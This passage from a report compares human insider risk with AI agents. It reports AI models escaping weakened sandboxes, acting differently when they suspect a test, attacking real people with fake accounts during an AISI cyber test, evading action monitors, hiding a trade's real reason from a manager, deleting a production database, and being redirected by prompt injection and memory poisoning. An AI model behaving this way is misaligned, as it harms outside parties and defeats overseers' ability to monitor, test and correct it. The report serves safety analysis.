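The definition of misalignment is broad enough to include this case, because nobody intended the AI agent to turn off an alert. A more useful distinction is whether the agent would have acted differently if it had understood what people wanted. Here it probably would have, so a clearer instruction might have prevented the problem. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face already knew they were exceeding their task, so explaining the task again would probably have achieved little.

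An employer needs protection against both misunderstandings and sabotage, because they can have the same outcome, such as a disabled alert that no longer warns the security team.

### Fewer escapes from the sandbox

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026), released with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It had previously rated the conduct of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, as better than that of most earlier Claude models. It had also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive.

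The next version, Mythos 5.2, did much better in one important test. Anthropic put its models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, and deliberately weakened it. It gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could complete only by escaping. It then counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports:

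| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

In 1,800 scenarios, these rates would mean about 700 escapes for Mythos 5 and 56 for Mythos 5.2. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but the gap of about four scenarios between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily be. The test is also demanding, because an honest model had to leave most of the tasks unfinished.

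But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic said this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Models that suspect a test

Test awareness is an AI model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is evaluating it. It has become much more common. According to a summary of *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, the rate had been 1 to 2 per cent in one Claude model and had reached 20.6 per cent in experimental models.

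AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of runs of one test, that it might be in an evaluation. This does not mean that the model was sure, or that the thought changed what it did.

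Anthropic's own measure is more relevant because it counts transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, the company's researchers found this in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

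The objection is a serious one, because a good test score may reveal little about a model that usually suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of all test runs, suspects a test in a share w of them, and never misbehaves when it is suspicious. All the misconduct then comes from the other runs:

**rate of misconduct when the model suspects nothing = r / (1 − w)**

With r at 3.1 per cent, as for Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox, this gives:

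| Runs in which the model suspects a test | Rate of misconduct in the other runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 78% |

This is a worst case, which assumes that suspicion makes the model behave perfectly. The last row also combines a figure from AISI's test with one from Anthropic's. The true rate could equally be 3.1 per cent in every row, and we cannot tell from the low score alone which is right.

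Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same level of test awareness by Anthropic's measure, but Mythos 5.1 used outside credentials or files more than six times as often. Test awareness therefore can't explain most of that difference. Better training of Opus 5.5 is a likely explanation, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Suspicion can make conduct better or worse

Researchers disagree about whether a model behaves more or less harmfully when it is aware of being tested. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. This fits the 2025 result for Claude Opus 4 and implies that tests make models look safer than they are.

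OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports the opposite in a different setting. Models that often reason about being tested heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests still helped to rank them. OpenAI thinks the gap depends partly on what a model believes the test is for. A model that thinks someone is checking its honesty has reason to be careful, while one that thinks it is playing a hacking game may treat a warning as part of the game.

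A second incident, in July 2026, shows the danger of the hacking-game assumption. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an outside project and used fake accounts to press a person to approve it. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to the Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

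Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that its targets were simulated. If it had sincerely believed this, the incident would look like an error, and better information should have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in simulated copies of the original evaluation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would do harm.

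They edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its mistakes all favoured carrying on. It wrongly concluded that real people were simulated, but never gave a faulty argument that a target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers.

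Honest mistakes would not all err in the same direction, so misalignment is the better explanation. The finding also makes the 2025 experiment harder to interpret. If a model can produce a belief to suit what it is about to do, its statement that a situation is real or simulated is weak evidence of what it would do in the other case. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it thought the test was a simulation.

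Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but agreed that the underlying failures were not specific to cybersecurity.

### What monitors miss

If tests cannot establish how an AI agent will behave, its operator has to monitor it while it works. Companies often use a second AI model to review the agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's December report found that both the actions and the reasoning are becoming less informative.

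Written reasoning helps a monitor most when a model needs to write in order to think. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without showing its working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model could solve problems that would take the student more than about six. OpenAI found that AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching.

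To test monitors that check only actions, AISI asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs.

These results are consistent with Anthropic's figure of 3.1 per cent, because Anthropic measured how often the model broke out unprompted, while AISI measured how well a pre-release version with its safeguards off could break out when asked. Mythos 5.2 appears much less likely to escape unprompted than Mythos 5, but better at escaping undetected than the earlier models AISI tested.

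The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated steps. AISI therefore still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. However, it sees no sign that models will become easier to monitor without deliberate effort.

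## Which lessons from securing people carry over to AI agents

Every measure against insider risk relies on some fact about people, such as their having a past that investigators can check or wanting to keep their jobs. AI agents can have an employee's access without sharing these traits, so whether a measure carries over depends on why, if at all, it works on people.

### Three views of the problem

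Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, argue that some ideas from personnel security apply to AI systems by analogy, though the underlying mechanisms are very different. They compare themselves to biologists, who learned to be wary of ascribing human traits to animals but later found real parallels, such as complex social relationships. They also call personnel security an immature discipline whose practices often rest on limited evidence. If nobody has shown that a measure works on people, its long use is no reason to expect it to work on AI agents. They are wary of AI research too, because AI companies fund much of it, and they compare this to tobacco companies paying for studies of smoking.

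Pistillo and colleagues go further, calling the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. They want the American government to extend its existing insider-risk programmes to AI models. Officials would test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and add controls to limit the harm from a model that gets past both. They would also decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and how to revoke that access.

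Another argument is that AI agents combine the hardest features of insiders and outsiders. A social network has millions of users, any of whom may be hostile, but its software can confine them to a few permitted actions. Its engineers need much wider access, but there are few enough of them for colleagues to review their changes, and the company can dismiss or prosecute anyone who abuses that access. AI agents may need as much access as the engineers and be as numerous as a large group of users. This argument assumes that the agents need wide access. A company that can divide the work into narrow tasks can treat its agents more like users.

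### Rules that say "a person"

*Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes an insider as "any person" who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Pistillo and colleagues report that most American insider rules use similar wording. An agency could therefore follow its insider rules exactly and never examine the AI model on its classified network. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this gap may make AI models a greater risk than staff, because programmes for detecting human insiders already exist.

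CISA revised its main insider threat guide on 9 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. The new material on AI covers people who use AI to deceive employees. It does not cover AI agents with their own access, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

Governments publish advice about AI agents, but they treat the agents as a cybersecurity issue. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that three American agencies, including CISA, have listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents involving rogue agents. Six agencies from five countries have also written joint guidance on using AI agents. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the agencies warn in this guidance that governance designed for people may not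 work well on AI agents.

In a survey of 600 heads of information security by the security vendor Trellix, 78 per cent said they counted AI agents and other machine identities as part of insider risk, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). But 52 per cent had not put any insider risk strategy into practice, so this wider definition may have changed little.

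Legislators could easily replace "person" with "person or AI agent" in a clearance rule, but deciding what the new rule required would be harder. An AI agent has no fingerprints or credit report to check, and officials would have to say whether a clearance covered a model, one version of it, or that version with a particular set of instructions and permissions.

### Does an insider need intentions?

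One objection to extending the rules is that calling an AI agent an insider implies it has intentions, which may mislead the people trying to stop it. Martin and Mercer, who raise this concern themselves, write that a language model's misleading answers do not show deceitful intent, because such models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense.

Martin and Mercer discuss an experiment in which a model traded shares for an imaginary company. It received an inside tip and acted on it, although it had information that managers disapproved of insider trading, and then consistently hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. They think this can be explained without human-like intent. The model's goal was to make money, and the managers' disapproval had no bearing on that goal. Most people would infer that they should do what the managers want, but the model did not. An investigator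 who looked for a grievance or a hidden loyalty would miss the badly specified goal.

The usual reply is that insider risk requires only access and harm, not intent. Pistillo and colleagues define it this way, and CISA counts it as an insider threat when an employee mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor. People often lack intent too. Besides the careless staff in the Ponemon survey, another 20 per cent of incidents involved compromised or manipulated users, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks*. Martin and Mercer's own definition supports the reply less well, because it requires an insider to betray trust.

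The reply is a convincing reason to include AI agents in insider programmes. Help Net Security reports that in June 2026 an AI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, including non-public files. Officials did not need to understand how the agent thinks before cutting off its access.

To prevent a similar incident, the organisation would need to know whether the AI agent had misunderstood its task. This is a question about behaviour, so researchers can test it, as they did with Mythos 5, without settling whether the model is conscious.

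### Screening: thousands of tests of one version

No check that employers make on job applicants applies directly to an AI model, but Martin and Mercer suggest some rough equivalents. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, resembles a CV. Where a company trained the model is a little like an applicant's nationality and education. A body such as AISI could keep a register of models' misconduct, which would work like a criminal record. The register would be the most useful of the three, because the developer writes the model card and has a product to sell.

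An AI model can be tested more thoroughly than a job applicant. A tester can put the model through the same temptation 10,000 times without it remembering earlier attempts, and can change one detail at a time to see what affects its behaviour.

Even so, a clean record proves less than it seems to. If a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, the chance that it behaves well in all of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, which gives a rule of thumb for a model that has passed every test:

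**highest plausible rate of misconduct = 3 / n**

After 10,000 test runs without an incident, the true incident rate could still be 0.03 per cent, or 300 incidents in a million tasks. To rule out lower rates, testers need more runs, and the number soon becomes impractical.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its code. The company's target is a chance below 1 in 10,000 that the agent causes unacceptable harm, such as a death or a loss of more than $10 million, in the next three months. If the agent did 1,000 tasks in that time, and each could cause such harm, the company would need about 30 million runs without such harm to show that it met the target. The company relies mainly on checking the code and on physical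 controls built into the robots.

The calculation also holds only if the test runs resemble real work. If the model recognises the tests, all 10,000 runs share the same flaw, and another 10,000 will not remove it, just as repeating a polygraph will not remove a flaw common to every session.

A test result also applies only to what the testers examined. Martin and Mercer warn that upgrading a model without checking the new version as carefully as the old one can change its behaviour. They also describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep adjusting an AI system's instructions until it behaves differently. Barrett and colleagues therefore define the system that the robot maker assesses as a combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions.

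A security clearance can go out of date without anyone noticing, but an organisation that controls its AI agents' software can know when that software changes and rerun its tests before using the new version. Agents that store memories between tasks are an exception, because those memories can change their behaviour without a software update.

Screening AI agents is easier than screening people when the fault is fairly common and the model does not hide it. Nobody yet knows how effective screening can be for a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

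### Ten thousand copies with the same fault

Spies are rare among staff, which is why most people who fail a polygraph are innocent. Threats are not necessarily rare among AI agents, because an organisation may run thousands of copies of one model. The copies share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine how a model behaves. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), a plan from Google DeepMind, puts insider threats at below 0.1 per cent of employees but says the share could be close to 100 per cent among a company's internal AI agents.

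Suppose that each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a threat, independently of the others, and that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that makes every copy a threat:

| | 10,000 employees | 10,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of threats | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that there are none | about 1 in 22,000 | 999 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all are threats | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

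The average number of threats is the same, but the organisation needs different precautions. It can expect a few threats among its staff at any time, and the honest majority limits what they can do. Copies of an AI agent will probably include no threats, but if one copy is a threat, the others may be too, and then there would be no honest majority to limit them.

Shared faults also have an advantage, because evidence about one copy is evidence about the others. The strict polygraph flagged 16 per cent of loyal staff and 80 per cent of spies. An equally accurate test, run on 1,000 copies of a model, should flag about 160 if the model is sound and about 800 if every copy is faulty. Those results are easy to tell apart, although a single failed test would be very weak evidence of a fault. An employer can't combine evidence from 1,000 employees in this way, because each is a separate case.

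This works only if the testers know how often the test wrongly flags a sound model, and if the fault appears often. A fault that appears in one task in 100,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 runs. Finding it is at least as hard as finding a spy among thousands of loyal staff.

Shared faults also make it more disruptive to act on a suspicion. If one engineer in a team of 100 does something alarming, the company can suspend that engineer and keep the other 99 working, but if one of 100 copies of an AI model does it, the company has reason to suspend them all. Managers will be tempted to explain the incident away, much as the Army kept Nidal Hasan because it was short of psychiatrists. But the company may be able to substitute an earlier version of the model, and a successful repair will fix every copy at once.

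The two-person rule carries over least well when one copy of a model checks another. The second copy may catch a careless mistake, because it starts afresh and has a different job. But it adds little protection against misalignment, because whatever led the first copy to attempt a harmful action may also lead the second to approve it.

Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check one another, which they compare to colleagues noticing an insider. This checking should help, although vendors train their models on much of the same text, and models from competing developers misbehaved in similar ways in both the blackmail tests and the copies of AISI's cybersecurity test. A human approver is more independent than any of these models, but far slower.

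### Motives that training can change

Employers influence staff through pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal or prison. None of these clearly influences an AI agent, which has no salary or freedom to lose. The bribe condition used for Coinbase's support workers includes the loss from being caught, and nobody knows what value that loss should have for an AI agent.

Martin and Mercer propose deterring people instead. Hostile states and criminals may not try to plant or manipulate an AI insider if they expect the organisation to detect and expose the attempt. This would not prevent misalignment that arises during a model's training, when there is no hostile person to deter.

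Developers can change a model's behaviour through training, and employers have no equivalent tool for their staff. If an employer could train a resentful clerk to stop wanting revenge, much of personnel security would be unnecessary. Better training probably explains much of the difference in sandbox escapes between recent Claude models.

But training rewards what developers can measure, and a model may learn to meet the measure without meeting the goal behind it, as Wells Fargo's bankers did. Martin and Mercer report that nearly all mainstream language models are sycophantic, meaning they tend to tell users what they want to hear. They attribute this to training that was meant to make the models helpful and honest but pushed them too far towards pleasing the customer. Developers also have to test a model to check how well training has worked, and the model may behave differently if it recognises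 the test.

Barrett and colleagues note that, according to the NPSA's guidance, harmful behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation. Their imaginary robot maker assumes that its AI agent is misaligned and deals only with capability and opportunity. This is prudent while nobody can verify a model's motives, but expensive. Banks and agencies can function with imperfect controls because most of their staff do not want to harm them. It is unknown whether AI agents' motives offer similar protection. If training becomes reliable, agents could be safer than people in this respect.

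### Complete logs that people have no time to read

Monitoring an AI agent is easier than monitoring an employee. A company can record every command the agent runs and every file it opens. Morale is also less of a concern. Martin and Mercer observe that AI systems do not take out grievances against their managers, so control may not have the hidden drawbacks it has with employees. The law is less of an obstacle too, although the logs will still contain information about customers and colleagues. In the Trellix survey, 46 per cent of respondents named limits set by privacy, law and compliance as a barrier to detecting insiders, making these the most common barrier.

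Many organisations have not taken advantage of this. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a bulletin from DCSA, the Pentagon's vetting agency, which found that 44 per cent of organisations surveyed had little or no view of what their AI agents were doing.

AI agents often work under an employee's login, so the log shows only that the employee's account opened a file. Nitin Pillai of Appgate, a company that sells access controls, wants every AI agent to have its own identity, according to MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*. This is sensible, and much easier than giving every employee a new identity check.

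Reviewing the logs is harder than collecting them. Suppose an AI agent takes one action every five seconds, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each action. An hour of the agent's work would take six hours to review. A company could review only the riskiest actions, but it would first have to identify them.

Speed also leaves less time to respond. The companies in the Trellix survey take about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. After Opexus fired him, Muneeb Akhter deleted a government database every 35 seconds. At that rate, a person could delete more than 1,500 in 15 hours, and an AI agent could work faster.

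American officials disagree about how closely people can supervise AI agents. At a conference in October 2026, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department official, doubted that agencies could involve a person at every step while they were losing staff and had limited help from contractors. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports that he preferred restricted access and continuous monitoring, with AI tools reporting back to employees. Rojas is more realistic about routine work, but agencies could still require human approval for a few dangerous actions.

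Other AI systems will do much of the reviewing, and they may share the faults of the agents they review. In January 2025, RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* predicted that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones, because AI systems can take in more information and are better at spotting patterns in it. AISI's later results on undetected sandbox escapes partly support this prediction, although its monitor caught most of the complicated escapes.

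False alarms do less harm when the suspect is an AI agent. A loyal employee who fails a polygraph may lose a career, while an AI agent that a monitor wrongly stops can resume work once someone has checked it. The organisation loses some time but has treated nobody unfairly, so it can stop AI agents on weaker evidence. Appgate is developing a switch that would stop them automatically. MeriTalk reports that organisations could still leave the decision to a person for the most important systems, because an unnecessary shutdown can be dangerous too.

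So recording what AI agents do is easier than recording what staff do, but judging it quickly enough is harder.

### Access for one task at a time

Least privilege carries over better than most measures because it does not depend on motives. It may work better on AI agents than on engineers, because an agent can receive permission for one task and lose it when the task ends, whereas an engineer may object or forget to give it up. John Sahlin of the contractor GDIT calls this "zero persistent anything". Rojas said he would not want to give an AI agent his own privileges.

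Someone still has to decide what access each task needs, and tasks such as repairing a large program may need a lot. AI agents can also accumulate access, as staff do. Martin and Mercer suggest that an agent might persuade a manager to grant it more by saying it can't do its work otherwise. The manager would often have no easy way to check.

Organisations can also use something less capable than an AI agent, an option they rarely have with people. For example, an ordinary program that copies the same ten files every night cannot choose to copy others. For repetitive tasks, ASD's ACSC, the Australian cyber security centre that helped write the six agencies' guidance, advises considering other solutions, including dropping tasks of little value.

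### Planted instructions in place of bribes

An outsider who wants to use an employee must usually bribe or threaten them. AI agents have no debts or families, so a kidnapping like the one before the Northern Bank robbery would not directly affect them. But an outsider can try to give an agent orders through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or document. An agent that reads the text may follow the instructions as if they came from its operator.

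Planting instructions for an AI agent can be far cheaper than bribing an employee, because repeating the attempt costs almost nothing. If an instruction works once in 1,000 attempts on average, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Wording that works on one agent is also likely to work on others with the same model and a similar task, because copies of a model share its weaknesses.

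The effects can also be delayed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document can alter an AI agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later. In one study it cites, attackers inserted false memories in 98.2 per cent of attempts by sending only ordinary queries, though this figure does not measure the harm that followed. An investigator would have to connect a strange action with a document the agent had read long before, which is hard if nobody kept the earlier log.

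Training an AI agent to be obedient does not protect it from manipulation, and may make it more vulnerable. Martin and Mercer cite research suggesting that models trained to follow instructions tend to be easier to manipulate. An employer wants its AI agents to follow the employer's instructions and ignore those in a stranger's email, but the model receives both as text.

Companies can reduce the danger by controlling what an AI agent can do after it reads material from outside. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal, quoted in MeriTalk, recommends placing these controls outside the model because "you can't expect the model to protect itself". For example, a company could block an agent that reads strangers' emails from sending files to new addresses. The agent would then be less useful to customers who had changed their address.

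Outside influence is therefore harder to manage in AI agents than in staff, at least for those that read material from strangers.

### Who answers for the harm

A court can imprison an employee who deletes a database, but not an AI agent that does the same. In May 2026 an AI agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that, according to the company's chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation.

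The blame might lie with the employee who set such a task, whoever granted the permission, or the model's developer. Martin and Mercer think it is unclear whether an AI system can be meaningfully accountable, and note that there is no agreement about who should be held accountable instead. In the Trellix survey, 69 per cent of security chiefs worried about their own liability, and 74 per cent said their board did not clearly understand the risk.

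This uncertainty could also help dishonest staff. An employee who wanted to steal files could tell an AI agent to copy them and later claim that the agent had acted on its own. If the employee and the agent used the same login, and nobody had kept the instructions, an investigator might be unable to disprove this. A bank has a similar difficulty with a manager who claims that robbers threatened his family.

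Making the organisation that uses an AI agent liable would give it a reason to limit the agent's permissions and keep good logs. Such a rule would probably have encouraged PocketOS to require confirmation before a deletion. But the organisation can't examine or repair a fault in the model's training, and developers would have too little reason to look for one if they were never liable. Accountability is currently harder to establish for AI agents than for people, but legislators and courts could settle much of it without any technical advance.

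### How far "functionally indistinguishable" holds

An AI agent can do the same kind of damage as a human insider. For example, a leaked list of secret sources endangers the same people whether an officer or an AI agent leaked it. This is enough to justify Pistillo and colleagues' main proposal, that agencies should start including AI models in their insider programmes.

The comparison with staff is much less accurate for defences. An organisation can't assume that supervision which works on its staff will work equally well on AI agents. Barrett and colleagues examined this assumption in an earlier Google DeepMind safety argument, which their imaginary robot maker had planned to reuse. They withdrew the assumption for lack of evidence, because AI systems differ from people in speed and in how much they produce. An AI system might do harm before its supervisors could respond, even if it made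 no attempt to hide. Pistillo and colleagues' own recommendations replace the interviews and financial checks used on staff with hostile testing.

An AI agent without a robot body has to send any secrets it steals through a computer system, or persuade a person to carry them. Staff can carry secrets out themselves, as Nathan Laatsch did when he took some out of the Defense Intelligence Agency in his socks, where no monitoring software could have detected them. Treating agents exactly like staff would waste the advantage this difference gives defenders, though Martin and Mercer expect the difference to shrink as robots and drones improve.
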